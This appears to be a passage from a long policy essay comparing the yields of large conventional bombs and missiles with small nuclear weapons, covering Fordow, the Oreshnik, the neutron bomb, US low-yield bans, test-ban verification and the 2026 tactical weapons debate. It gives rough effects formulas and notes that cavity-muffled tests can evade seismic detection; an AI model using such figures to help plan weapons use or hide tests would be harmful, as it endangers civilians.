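| Weapon | Blast, in tons of TNT | Radius of 4.6 psi | Radius of a 500-rem dose |
|---|---|---|---|
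| 20-ton nuclear weapon | 10 | 200 m | 400 m |
| MOAB | 11 | 210 m | None |
| "Father of All Bombs," at 25 tons | 25 | 280 m | None |
| "Father of All Bombs," as claimed | 44 | 330 m | None |

The blasts of the MOAB and the nuclear weapon are too close to rank. If 60 percent of the nuclear energy goes into blast, as Sublette assumes, the nuclear weapon's blast is slightly larger. The Russian bomb has the larger blast at either yield, but even at 44 tons its blast does not reach as far as the nuclear weapon's lethal radiation. The scaling is least reliable close to a fuel-air explosion, which starts from a wide cloud, and it leaves out the extra damage that longer-lasting blast pressure can do.

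The MOAB produces a blast similar to that of a Davy Crockett round, but it weighs almost 300 times as much and needs a large aircraft to deliver it.

### The heaviest bomb and the buried plant at Fordow

The heaviest bomb in American service, the GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, produces a much smaller explosion than the MOAB. It weighs about 12.3 metric tons but holds only 2.4 metric tons of explosive. Most of the rest is a thick steel case for penetrating the ground, as in the Grand Slam. A fuse sets the bomb off at a chosen depth.

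The Air Force claims it can penetrate up to 60 meters, without specifying the material. Analysts at Janes, a defense publisher, put its reach at 60 meters of earth or 18 meters of concrete. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow is probably more than 80 meters underground, beneath limestone.

On 22 June 2025, seven American B-2 bombers dropped GBU-57 bombs in combat for the first time, twelve on Fordow and two on the enrichment plant at Natanz. The twelve bombs at Fordow held about 29 metric tons of explosive, so together they released more energy than the higher-yield Davy Crockett nuclear warhead would have, though in twelve separate explosions.

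Early intelligence assessments and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that the American and Israeli strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program by perhaps only months, according to Davenport (2025) in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. President Trump claimed the strikes had obliterated it. Part of the difficulty was that Iran had time to prepare between Israel's first attack on 13 June and the American strikes. It may have used that time to move centrifuges and uranium out and reinforce tunnels with concrete, according to *Trump may send US troops to neutralize Iran’s highly enriched uranium*, from CISAC, a research center at Stanford University. American bombers used the GBU-57 again in the 2026 war with Iran, dropping ten in the first 36 hours by one early count.

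A nuclear weapon would have had a military advantage at Fordow. According to Newsquawk's *US President Trump wants to strike Iran only if the US can* (2025), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (successor to the agency that ran Minor Scale) had concluded that the GBU-57 would not go deep enough. Two defense officials said that briefers had told them before the raid that perhaps only a tactical nuclear weapon could destroy the plant.

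The Guardian also reported that Trump was not considering a nuclear weapon. Two people familiar with the White House meetings said that neither the defense secretary nor the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had presented the possibility to him. An unnamed official denied this account to Fox News, saying that "none of the options are off the table," according to Common Dreams' *Alarm as White House Says Trump Has Not Ruled Out Dropping Nuclear* (2025). Governments often use that phrase to avoid ruling anything out, so it is weak evidence of planning for a nuclear strike. The available reporting, which all depends on anonymous sources, suggests that specialists discussed a nuclear weapon as a technical matter but that no one proposed it to the president.

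The non-nuclear alternatives were unattractive. *Options for Targeting Iran's Fordow Nuclear Facility*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, warned that the GBU-57 might not fully destroy the plant and suggested that Israeli sabotage deserved more attention. The Irish Times' *Trump caution on US involvement linked to doubts about 'bunker buster' bomb* (2025) describes an Israeli proposal, which Trump dismissed, to land commandos by helicopter to fight their way in and blow up the plant. After the raid, CISAC examined the option of sending American troops to deal with the remaining uranium.

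The United States thus chose a conventional attack on Fordow that was not certain to succeed, although a nuclear weapon might have destroyed the site. This choice is consistent with a strong taboo against nuclear use, but it does not show that the taboo was the cause. A nuclear explosion in the ground at Fordow would have produced heavy fallout, and a government that felt no taboo might have rejected it for that reason alone.

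### Missiles that governments compare to nuclear weapons

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new medium-range missile, the Oreshnik, at a weapons factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. A week later President Vladimir Putin said that firing two, three or four of them in one strike would be "comparable in strength to a nuclear strike." TASS's *Several Oreshnik missiles equivalent to nuclear strike, do not harm environment* reports that he added that the strike would still not be nuclear because the missile was accurate, carried no nuclear device and caused no contamination. The same day he told Russia's allies that the Oreshnik was certainly not a weapon of mass destruction, according to TASS's *Oreshnik’s massive strike comparable to nuclear weapons*.

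The missile releases six warheads, each of which drops six projectiles. These appear to contain no explosive and do their damage by speed. The energy of a moving object is

E = ½ × m × v²

where m is its mass and v its speed. Meduza's *Introducing the Oreshnik* (2024) gives a payload of 1.5 metric tons, from a Russian government website, and Putin's figure for the speed, ten times that of sound, or about 3,400 meters per second. The whole payload then carries 8.7 gigajoules, equivalent to 2.1 tons of TNT. Four missiles would carry about 8 tons, a little less than the smaller Davy Crockett's yield of 10.

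Other estimates fall in the same range. NV's *Experts question Moscow's claims about Oreshnik missile power* cites a Ukrainian calculation of 52 to 95 kilograms of TNT for each projectile, or 7.5 to 14 tons for four missiles. *Russia's November 21 Missile Attack on Dnipro* (Rehbein and Swegle, 2025) gives 1.8 tons for a mass of 800 kilograms at eleven times the speed of sound, but its own figure of 7 megajoules per kilogram works out to about 1.3 tons.

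Putin's comparison is therefore roughly right only for the energy of the smallest nuclear weapons. About 7,000 Oreshniks would carry as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. Even for the smallest nuclear weapons, the effects differ, because four missiles would divide their energy among 144 projectiles. Each projectile would release most of its share into the ground, with little blast and few fragments.

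The three strikes so far support this. After the third, on Bila Tserkva in May 2026, the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that videos showed no explosive flashes and that emergency services had found damaged garages and a small fire. A Ukrainian blogger compared one crater to that of an artillery shell. The missile is also inaccurate, and an open-source investigation concluded that the projectiles fired at Dnipro may have missed the factory. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher at the University of Oslo, told The Kyiv Independent that he saw very limited military use for it.

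Rehbein and Swegle suggest that a better-designed warhead might approach the damage of a nuclear weapon with a yield of a few tens of tons. An 800-kilogram warhead that broke into 16,000 fragments of 50 grams could put one in every square meter over about 4 acres. That may match the nuclear weapon's damage to soft targets such as parked aircraft, but a 20-ton nuclear explosion would also give people in the open a lethal dose of radiation over about 124 acres. Covering that area with fragments would take about 30 of the warheads.

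South Korea's Hyunmoo-5, which the army first displayed in October 2024, more plausibly matches the energy of a small nuclear weapon. The South Korean press has compared the missile to one and reports that it carries a warhead of about 8 metric tons for use against North Korean bunkers. At ten times the speed of sound, a warhead of that weight would have kinetic energy equal to about 11 tons of TNT, as much as a MOAB releases. That estimate is probably too high because, as Meduza notes, a very fast projectile may break up near the surface and has to slow down to penetrate deeply. The explosive would add little energy. If it made up a fifth of the warhead's weight, as in the GBU-57, it would weigh less than 2 metric tons.

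### Klare's warning

Michael Klare, a peace studies scholar at Hampshire College, warned in the 1980s that powerful conventional weapons would erode the firebreak between conventional and nuclear war. In MERIP's *The Era of Super Violence* (1983), he described "near-nuclear weapons" that combined the accuracy of guided bombs, the wide coverage of cluster bombs and the power of fuel-air explosives. His examples, none of them giant bombs, included the West German MW-1, which scattered small munitions from an aircraft, and the American "Assault Breaker" program for attacking tank formations. He thought such weapons could also destroy whole towns.

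Klare described how this could lead to nuclear war in MERIP's *Intervention and the Nuclear Firebreak in the Middle East* (1984). Arms sales had given Middle Eastern armies weapons nearly as good as those of the superpowers, so American troops sent there would have to fight at the highest conventional level from the start. A leaked Pentagon memo estimated that as many as 60 percent of them might be killed or wounded within two months. With no stronger conventional weapons available, commanders would turn to nuclear ones. The change would seem small because designers were also building smaller nuclear weapons, such as neutron shells, and the same troops trained to fire both kinds.

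Others at the time drew the opposite conclusion, that an army with better conventional weapons would have less need of nuclear ones. In May 1984, the Federation of American Scientists reported on American and British studies that urged NATO to build up its conventional forces because nuclear weapons were losing political acceptance and credibility.

As Klare predicted, armies have since used very powerful conventional weapons, including large fuel-air explosives, the MOAB, the GBU-57 and the Oreshnik. No government has followed any of them with a nuclear weapon. But the disaster that he expected to force a choice about using nuclear weapons never happened. In the 1991 Gulf War, American troops fought a large army equipped with Soviet weapons, and about 150 of the more than 500,000 Americans died in battle. The record is therefore evidence against a gradual erosion of the line between conventional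 and nuclear weapons, but much weaker evidence about what a nuclear power would do if it were losing a war.

Fordow came closer to his scenario in one respect, because the strongest conventional bomb for the task might not have been enough. The United States used it anyway, and again the following year. In that case a near-nuclear weapon substituted for a nuclear one, as predicted in the 1984 studies.

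Klare also assumed that the gap in destructive power between nuclear and conventional weapons helped keep armies from crossing the firebreak, but their yields already overlapped when he wrote. *Nuclear Conventional Firebreaks*, published by the Washington defense institute CSBA, instead traces the firebreak to the view that nuclear weapons were meant to prevent wars, while conventional arms could still win them. Larger conventional bombs do not weaken that view.

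Russian thinking gives Klare some support. In 2003 Andrei Kokoshin, a political scientist close to the Kremlin, proposed using powerful long-range conventional weapons as a "final warning" before the selective use of low-yield nuclear warheads, according to Meduza. The proposal still depends on a clear line between the two, because the warning works only if the enemy can see that Russia has not yet used nuclear weapons. Starchak (2024), in *Russia’s Hypersonic Missile Attack on Ukraine Was an Attempt at Blackmail*, judged that the Dnipro strike was really meant to intimidate Europeans. By September 2026 Russia had not fired a fourth Oreshnik at Ukraine, although a member of its parliament was threatening to do so, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times*.

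Klare's worry about forces that can fire both conventional and nuclear weapons has held up better than his worry about the power of conventional weapons. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, and a country that sees the launch cannot tell whether the warheads are nuclear or conventional. Russia warned the United States about half an hour before the Dnipro strike. Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, told RFE/RL that Russia may also be giving notice a day ahead, so that nobody mistakes the launch for an intercontinental missile launch.

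## Proposals for new low-yield nuclear weapons and the laws against them, 1977–2026

While conventional bombs grew more powerful, American designers proposed nuclear weapons that would do less damage than those the Army already had. Opponents objected to the new weapons largely because they would do less damage.

### The neutron bomb

In June 1977 Walter Pincus of The Washington Post reported that the American nuclear weapons budget included money for an "enhanced radiation" warhead, which newspapers called the neutron bomb. The Army wanted it for the Lance, a short-range missile stationed in Europe, and planned a similar shell for its 8-inch howitzers. Samuel Cohen, a physicist at RAND, had proposed the idea in 1958.

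A neutron bomb uses a small fission explosion to fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each fusion releases about 80 percent of its energy in one very fast neutron, and designers build the weapon to let as many neutrons as possible escape. According to the figures given earlier, prompt radiation carries about 45 percent of the weapon's energy and blast about 30 percent.

These shares, combined with the formulas used earlier for the Davy Crockett, give rough estimates for a one-kiloton neutron weapon. It would wreck wooden houses out to about 620 meters and give people in the open a lethal dose of radiation out to about 1,290 meters. An ordinary fission weapon would need a yield of about 9 kilotons to deliver the same dose at that distance, and it would wreck houses across six times the area. The neutron weapon's lethal radiation covers about four times the area of its severe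 blast, about the same ratio as for the 20-ton Davy Crockett.

The Army wanted the weapon because Soviet tanks would have advanced through West Germany, where villages often lie only a few kilometers apart. A neutron shell could disable tank crews through their armor while leaving most of a nearby village standing. Supporters thought NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons would be more believable if carrying it out did not mean destroying the country NATO was defending.

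Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat, called the neutron bomb a symbol of the perversion of thinking because it seemed to value property above people. Soviet propaganda repeated the criticism. It was unfair when the bomb was compared with the weapons already in Germany, because a 9-kiloton fission warhead would have killed the same people with radiation and many more with blast and fire.

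Other critics argued more convincingly that leaders would be readier to fire the weapon because it would do less damage. They also doubted that Germany would be spared, because stopping an invasion might take hundreds of shells and the Soviet Union could reply with much larger weapons.

President Jimmy Carter asked the European allies to agree to accept the neutron bomb before he decided to build it, so that they would share responsibility. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, took a political risk by supporting deployment on condition that another country on the continent also accepted the weapon. In April 1978, with an agreement nearly ready, Carter postponed production. President Ronald Reagan ordered production in 1981 but kept the weapons in the United States. The Army's 8-inch shell had a yield of 100 tons to 1.1 kilotons. The United States made 325 shells with a neutron option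 and 225 without one, and the Army retired them all by the end of 1992.

### A proposal for 10, 100 and 1,000 tons

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range ground-launched nuclear missiles. The American stock of tactical weapons eventually shrank by more than 90 percent, to about 200, according to Andreas Kluth's column *Tactical nukes are a gateway drug to Armageddon* in The Korea Times.

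That same autumn, Thomas Dowler and Joseph Howard, two analysts at Los Alamos, proposed a new generation of much smaller nuclear weapons in a Strategic Review article, "Countering the Threat of the Well-Armed Tyrant." They had the Gulf War in mind, and thought American troops might next face a dictator armed with chemical, biological or even a few nuclear weapons. The United States could destroy his country, but he might guess that no president would kill so many civilians to punish one man. They worried that the size of American weapons would deter the United States from using them.

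They suggested a warhead with a yield equal to 10 tons of TNT that would burrow into the ground and destroy command bunkers, a 100-ton warhead to destroy incoming missiles, and a 1,000-ton warhead for use against troops. The 10-ton weapon would have had the same yield as the lower-yield version of the Davy Crockett.

Dowler and Howard saw reluctance to use nuclear weapons as a weakness that an enemy could exploit, and they hoped to reduce it with weapons that kept the damage in proportion to the target. Anyone who valued that reluctance had reason to oppose the new weapons even if they worked as promised.

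### The Spratt-Furse ban

Congress took the opposing view in November 1993 and barred the secretary of energy, whose department runs the weapons laboratories, from "research and development which could lead to the production" of a new low-yield nuclear weapon. Representatives John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse, both Democrats, sponsored the ban as a section of the annual defense authorization act. It applied to nuclear weapons with a yield of less than 5 kilotons, which included all three of Dowler and Howard's designs.

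The ban covered only weapons that had not yet entered production. It allowed the laboratories to modify existing weapons for safety and reliability, and to study small weapons that other countries might build. They could also design a device of less than 5 kilotons for a test, even if it would have been illegal to develop the same explosive as a weapon.

Supporters of the ban argued that very small nuclear weapons would blur the distinction between nuclear and conventional war and make nuclear use more likely. They also argued that the United States had little need of new nuclear weapons because it had just defeated Iraq with conventional ones, and that developing them would make it harder to persuade other countries to do without nuclear weapons. Opponents replied that Congress was preventing the laboratories from even studying weapons that a future president might need.

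The act's supporters wanted to preserve the expectation that no country would use nuclear weapons of any size. They meant the 5-kiloton threshold to prevent new weapons with yields so low that an official could easily present them as ordinary bombs. They saw no moral difference between a 4-kiloton weapon and a 6-kiloton one. The exact figure mattered little as long as it was far above the yield of any conventional bomb, and 5 kilotons was more than a hundred times the yield of the largest.

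A 5-kiloton limit could work for this ban because Congress could write it into law and the laboratories knew the intended yields of their own designs. The same limit would probably fail between enemies who had to guess each other's yields. The ban also restricted only development, so breaking it would not have started a nuclear war.

The act stopped the government from designing new weapons in this range but did not apply to those already built. The United States kept versions of the B61, a bomb dropped from aircraft, that crews could set to a yield of about 300 tons.

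### The repeal in 2003

President George W. Bush's administration asked Congress to repeal the ban in 2003. Officials complained that the words "could lead to" discouraged research, because scientists could not be sure where almost any new idea might lead. They said they had no plan to build a small weapon and wanted only the freedom to study one. They also returned to Dowler and Howard's argument that hostile governments were putting weapons and command posts deep underground, and that a president might want to destroy them without killing everyone nearby.

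Democrats, led in the Senate by Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy, answered that research would create pressure to build and then test the weapons. They thought describing the weapons as small would make nuclear war seem manageable. They also pointed out that the United States was asking North Korea and Iran to give up their nuclear programs while looking for new uses for its own weapons.

Part of the dispute was technical. Robert Nelson, a physicist at Princeton, had argued in 2001 that even a very small weapon could not go deep enough to trap its own fallout. American testers had buried their underground explosions at a depth of at least about

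d = 120 × W^(1/3)

where d is in meters and W is the yield in kilotons. A 10-ton explosion needs about 26 meters by this rule, and a one-kiloton explosion needs 120 meters. By comparison, the GBU-57 reaches perhaps 18 meters in concrete, and any penetrator leaves an open hole above it, which the testers would have filled. A small weapon would produce much less fallout than a large one, so supporters were right that it would reduce the harm, but some fallout would escape.

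In May 2003 the Senate voted 51 to 43 against Feinstein and Kennedy's attempt to keep the ban on research and development of low-yield nuclear weapons. The House first proposed a compromise that would have allowed research but not development. The final act, which Bush signed in November, repealed the whole ban. The repeal did not authorize testing, acquiring or deploying a low-yield weapon, and the act required the Energy Department to get specific approval from Congress before starting engineering development.

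The repeal had little immediate effect. A year later Congress refused to fund the research program on new weapon concepts, and no new weapon below 5 kilotons followed. The ban had kept new weapons out of the gap for ten years, but Congress could repeal it by majority vote and could also keep weapons out of the gap without a ban by withholding money.

### From permitted yields to zero

Governments also had to choose between a numerical limit and a complete ban when they negotiated restrictions on nuclear tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test above 150 kilotons underground. Each could easily detect an explosion of that size, but they argued for years about whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the strength of its seismic waves. Hard rock at the main Soviet site carried these waves better than the rock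 in Nevada, so American analysts who relied on data from Nevada could overestimate a Soviet yield by a factor of about three.

Negotiators in Geneva began work on a complete test ban in 1994, but the nuclear powers at first wanted to exempt very small tests. By most accounts, the United States wanted to allow explosions equal to 4 pounds of TNT, while Russia preferred a limit of about 10 tons and France preferred 100 to 200 tons. In 1995 the Pentagon pressed for 500 tons. The figures differed because laboratories with different experience and computers could learn different things from a test of a given size.

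Any permitted yield would have favored some countries over others. States without nuclear weapons also objected that such an allowance would let the nuclear powers keep testing at limited yields. JASON, a group of scientists who advised the American government, concluded in August 1995 that the United States did not need tests of up to 500 tons to keep its existing weapons reliable. On 10 August, France announced its support for a complete ban, and President Bill Clinton did the same the next day. Britain and Russia followed. In September 1996 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion."

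This outcome fits Schelling's argument that zero is the easiest limit to settle on. Unlike the parties in his argument, these governments could talk to each other, but they still failed to agree on a limit above zero. Zero was not obvious to them from the start. They settled on it after more than a year of negotiation, helped by evidence that small tests were of limited value.

Even a limit of zero yield needed some interpretation, because a few atoms split in any piece of plutonium, and laboratories still wanted to shock plutonium with chemical explosives to study how it behaves. The United States understands the treaty to forbid a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which each generation of splitting atoms causes at least as many splits in the next. Experiments that stay below that point are called "subcritical," and the American, Russian and Chinese governments have all acknowledged conducting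 them. Whether a chain reaction sustains itself is still a difference of kind, but inspectors would find it hard to detect from outside a sealed chamber.

Schelling thought the strongest reason to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was that it would strengthen the worldwide revulsion against nuclear weapons, and he said he had never heard either side in the Senate use that argument. Krepon quotes this passage from Schelling's Nobel lecture in *Tom Schelling, Mini-Nukes and the Nuclear Taboo*. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty has never entered into force, although its monitoring network is running.

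### Accusations of very small tests

A zero-yield limit is harder to verify than a 150-kiloton limit because violations can be arbitrarily small. Seismometers can detect a large test anywhere on Earth, but they can't detect from a distance a chain reaction that releases only as much energy as a few pounds of TNT. In 2019 an American intelligence chief said Russia was probably conducting tests that broke the zero-yield standard, but he published no evidence.

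In late October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He then claimed that Russia and China were secretly testing. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. China denied it. Another State Department official said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a signal of magnitude 2.75 from the direction of China's test site.

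Robert Floyd, who heads the organization that runs the treaty's monitoring network, said that it can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more. Its stations had recorded two very small seismic events at the time, but they were too weak for the analysts to determine the cause. A formula that seismologists derived for hard rock at the main Soviet test site shows why both sides could claim support from such a signal:

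m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(W)

Here m is the magnitude and W is the yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tons. But setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity can muffle its signal to resemble that of an explosion 70 times smaller, so a muffled test of nearly 400 tons could have produced the same magnitude. The calculation is rough because the formula comes from larger explosions at another site. An earthquake could also produce a signal of this size. The seismic record is consistent with the American accusation but does not prove it.

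A permitted yield of 500 tons would have avoided this dispute, since the yield is lower even in the American account. But it would have caused others, because explosions of 400 and 600 tons would be difficult to tell apart, especially if either country muffled its tests. Governments that choose a limit of zero lose some ability to catch small violations but get a much clearer rule.

The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992. According to Defense Daily's *State Department Arms Control Chief*, DiNanno told senators that the government was still assessing the question of testing and had not decided what a testing program would look like. He also said he had not taken part in any discussions about atmospheric testing.

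### The W76-2 and the B61-12

The United States now has two types of nuclear weapon that officials and critics regularly call low-yield or tactical. The B61-12, the newest version of the B61, has selectable yields, which published estimates put at 300 tons, 1.5 kilotons, 10 kilotons and 50 kilotons. The W76-2 is a warhead for the Trident II submarine missile. The government has not announced its yield, but outside estimates range from about 5 to 8 kilotons, compared with 90 kilotons for the version it came from.

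The first Trump administration proposed the W76-2 in 2018, and a submarine first carried it in late 2019. Officials argued that Russia might fire a small nuclear weapon early in a war, expecting the United States to back down because it could respond quickly only with large warheads. The W76-2 could arrive within minutes and did not depend on aircraft getting through Russian defenses.

The Spratt-Furse ban would probably not have stopped the W76-2 or the B61-12. Most estimates put the W76-2's yield at or above the ban's 5-kiloton threshold, and the B61-12 inherited its 300-ton setting from bombs that existed before 1993. Congress had set the threshold with tiny battlefield weapons in mind, but the W76-2, the most disputed new weapon of the next generation, had several hundred times the yield of a Davy Crockett round.

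The table compares the yields with the 11-ton MOAB, again assuming that half the nuclear energy goes into blast and that every weapon bursts at the best height.

| Weapon | Yield in tons of TNT | Blast compared with the MOAB | Radius of 4.6 psi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOAB | 11 | 1 | 210 m |
| B61-12, lowest setting | 300 | 14 times | 500 m |
| W76-2 | 5,000–8,000 | 230–360 times | 1,260–1,470 m |
| B61-12, highest setting | 50,000 | 2,300 times | 2,690 m |

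The overlap between nuclear and conventional yields has therefore disappeared from the known American arsenal. Even Russia's "Father of All Bombs," at its claimed 44 tons, has about a seventh of the B61-12's lowest yield. The difference in damage is smaller than the difference in yield. At that yield, the B61-12 would wreck houses over an area nearly six times as large as the MOAB would, though it would also give people in the open a lethal dose of radiation out to about 670 meters.

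### The Pentagon review of 2026

In March 2026 the Pentagon announced a review of its nuclear strategy in place of the formal Nuclear Posture Review that recent administrations had published. On 5 August Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of American nuclear forces, previewed the results at a conference near Omaha. Colby wanted "rationally employable, limited options" that might keep a war from escalating out of control, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

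Colby contrasted these options with a plan to "blow up the world" or to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack. NBC News reported that the review would give less weight to the second aim, known as damage limitation, which requires a large force of strategic warheads. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that putting less emphasis on damage limitation could make nuclear war less likely, because an enemy that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has reason to launch them early. The association supported that change but strongly opposed building more tactical weapons.

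Colby and Correll did not name any new weapon or yield. They said that declared American policy on when to use nuclear weapons would not change, but they said little about whether the new options were for first use or only for retaliation. Colby's earlier writings suggest that he has considered both. In 2014 he predicted that Washington might turn to nuclear weapons to compensate for conventional inferiority in a war over Taiwan, and in 2022 he recommended limited strikes on things the Chinese government values, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

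### A credible reply or an easier choice

Supporters of new tactical weapons usually begin their case with a scenario in which an enemy has already used one. Victoria Coates, a former deputy national security adviser now at the Heritage Foundation, asked Kluth to suppose that China fired a small nuclear weapon at an American aircraft carrier, which might kill a few thousand sailors. If the president had only strategic warheads, he would have to choose between killing millions of people, which would invite attacks on American cities, and not responding with nuclear weapons.

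China's leaders could foresee that choice before they fired. If they expected the president to hold back, the strategic warheads, however powerful, would not deter them from a small attack. A small American weapon would give the president a reply he might actually order, so China would be less likely to fire. On this view, a weapon that is easier to use makes nuclear war less likely, because the enemy believes the threat and the United States never has to carry it out.

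Supporters add that the present balance is unfavorable. The Heritage Foundation (2026) puts Russia's lead over NATO in nonstrategic nuclear weapons at roughly ten to one, and about half of the American weapons are at air bases in Europe, far from China. CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* presents a similar argument, that the United States may need a larger and more varied arsenal to manage escalation in regional wars.

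Coates overstated the gap when she called the existing choices "essentially doomsday weapons," since the W76-2 and the B61-12 already offer much lower yields. A supporter could reply that neither suits a war in the Pacific very well. An aircraft must carry the B61-12 close to its target, and launching a W76-2 reveals the position of a submarine that also carries strategic warheads. These drawbacks support building different missiles and bases, but they do not show a need for still lower yields.

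Christopher Preble of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told Kluth that the president also has strong conventional responses, such as attacks on China's command centers. Preble doubted that China would use nuclear weapons first, because doing so would make it an outcast. But if the United States used them first, China would be under great pressure to respond with its own. The new weapons might therefore do little to prevent a Chinese first strike while making an American one more tempting.

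Conor Donlevy (2026) raised the same concern in *New Tactical Nuclear Weapons are a Strategic Blunder*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. He argued that a weapon with supposedly limited effects raises the chance that a leader will use it and break the taboo that has stood since 1945. He also doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear exchange limited once it began.

Escalation could happen by mistake as well as by choice. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, told Kluth that there was no guarantee either side could stop after a handful of small explosions. A Chinese commander who saw more missiles coming could not tell whether they carried conventional warheads, carried small nuclear ones, or were part of an attack on China's nuclear forces. This problem is acute for the W76-2, because it flies on the same missile as much larger warheads. A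 low yield limits the damage of the first explosion, but the enemy may have to decide how to respond before anyone has measured that yield.

Joe Cirincione, a nuclear policy analyst, wrote that almost every war game involving tactical weapons had escalated rapidly into global war, according to Firstpost's *‘Blurring line between conventional, nuclear forces’* (2026). The games are a reason for caution, but they cannot show whether a real conflict would escalate the same way, because players do not face real destruction and the designers decide which choices players have.

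Both sides agree that a smaller weapon is easier to use, but they disagree about whose behavior this will change most. It supports deterrence if it mainly affects an enemy considering a first strike, but weakens the barrier to nuclear use if it mainly affects the president who controls the weapon. Cold War history is compatible with either view. The United States deployed thousands of tactical nuclear weapons and never fired one in war, which suggests having them does not make use inevitable. But no enemy fired one at American forces either, so nobody has learned whether a small nuclear response would end a nuclear exchange or enlarge it.

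The deterrence argument also does not justify every use Colby has discussed. It supports having a small nuclear weapon to answer a small nuclear attack, but not firing one first to rescue a losing conventional army. Firing first would start the nuclear use that the threat of a reply is supposed to prevent.

### Congress and the review by the end of November 2026

*U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 10 June, before Colby spoke, the Senate Armed Services Committee recommended two new nonstrategic nuclear weapons in its draft of the annual defense authorization act. Both would be cruise missiles, one launched from the ground and the other from aircraft, in addition to the nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines that the Navy plans to field by 2032. The draft classifies the two weapons by range, calling them "theater-range", whereas the 1993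 act used a yield threshold.

Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July, but their objection was to the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the bill was still unresolved after the November elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. A separate Senate spending bill listed $77.1 million for a new nuclear bomb called the B94, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Cuts Navy Shipbuilding and Battleship Funds* (2026). That bill was also only a committee proposal, and the article gave no yield for the bomb.

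On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The sentence, which Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985, makes no exception for small weapons. Donlevy thought planning for a limited nuclear war contradicted it. Colby could answer that he wants the weapons to prevent such a war, so the declaration does little to settle their dispute.

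Five days later, Democratic Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley urged Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to drop the plans, warning about "lower-yield weapons that leaders may perceive to be more 'usable,'" according to Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy*. The Pentagon had refused an earlier request for information about its program to speed up new weapons, as Kommersant's *Мал да опасен* ("Small but Dangerous") reported. The senators asked for a classified briefing and answers by 15 December, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*. By the end of November, the Pentagon had not published its review, and Congress had not given final approval to either of the new theater-range weapons.

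## Explanations of why the line held, and the experiments that test them, 1999–2026

Whether new tactical weapons would make nuclear war more likely depends partly on why no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If leaders have held back because the weapons do so much damage, a far less destructive one could end their restraint, but if they avoid using any nuclear weapon, whatever its size, a lower yield should change little. Scholars have proposed about half a dozen explanations, and the record of non-use fits nearly all of them.

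### What each explanation predicts for a 20-ton weapon

The simplest explanation is that leaders fear the enemy's reply. A government that attacks a nuclear power may lose its own cities, while one that attacks a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally has much less to fear. A lower yield should weaken this restraint if leaders expect a small attack to bring a small reply, but they may not. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a study of non-use in the journal International Organization, reports that President Kennedy told a meeting on NATO policy in December 1962 that after resorting to nuclear weapons "one moves into a whole new world" and that nothing could then prevent escalation. The Army already had Davy Crocketts in service.

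The same article points out that deterrence depends on how much damage retaliation would do and how likely it seems. Smaller weapons reduce the damage but make retaliation more believable. Fear of retaliation therefore gives no clear prediction about small weapons, which is why Coates and Preble could both appeal to it.

Another explanation is that nuclear weapons are seldom the best weapon for a military task. Commanders have conventional weapons that destroy most targets without contaminating the ground their own troops have to cross. On this view, a nuclear weapon with a 20-ton yield is even less worth using than a larger one, since a MOAB produces about the same blast, except in tasks where the nuclear weapon's light weight or radiation matters.

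Tannenwald argued in a 1999 article and her 2007 book *The Nuclear Taboo* that revulsion at Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew into a moral taboo, a shared belief that nuclear use is wrong whatever the military advantage. In her account, the taboo applies to all nuclear weapons, however small. Some leaders come to find nuclear use unthinkable, and others hold back because they expect the public to condemn it. She told Washington Monthly that the most important restraint on nuclear weapons is that "we think of them as different from conventional weapons."

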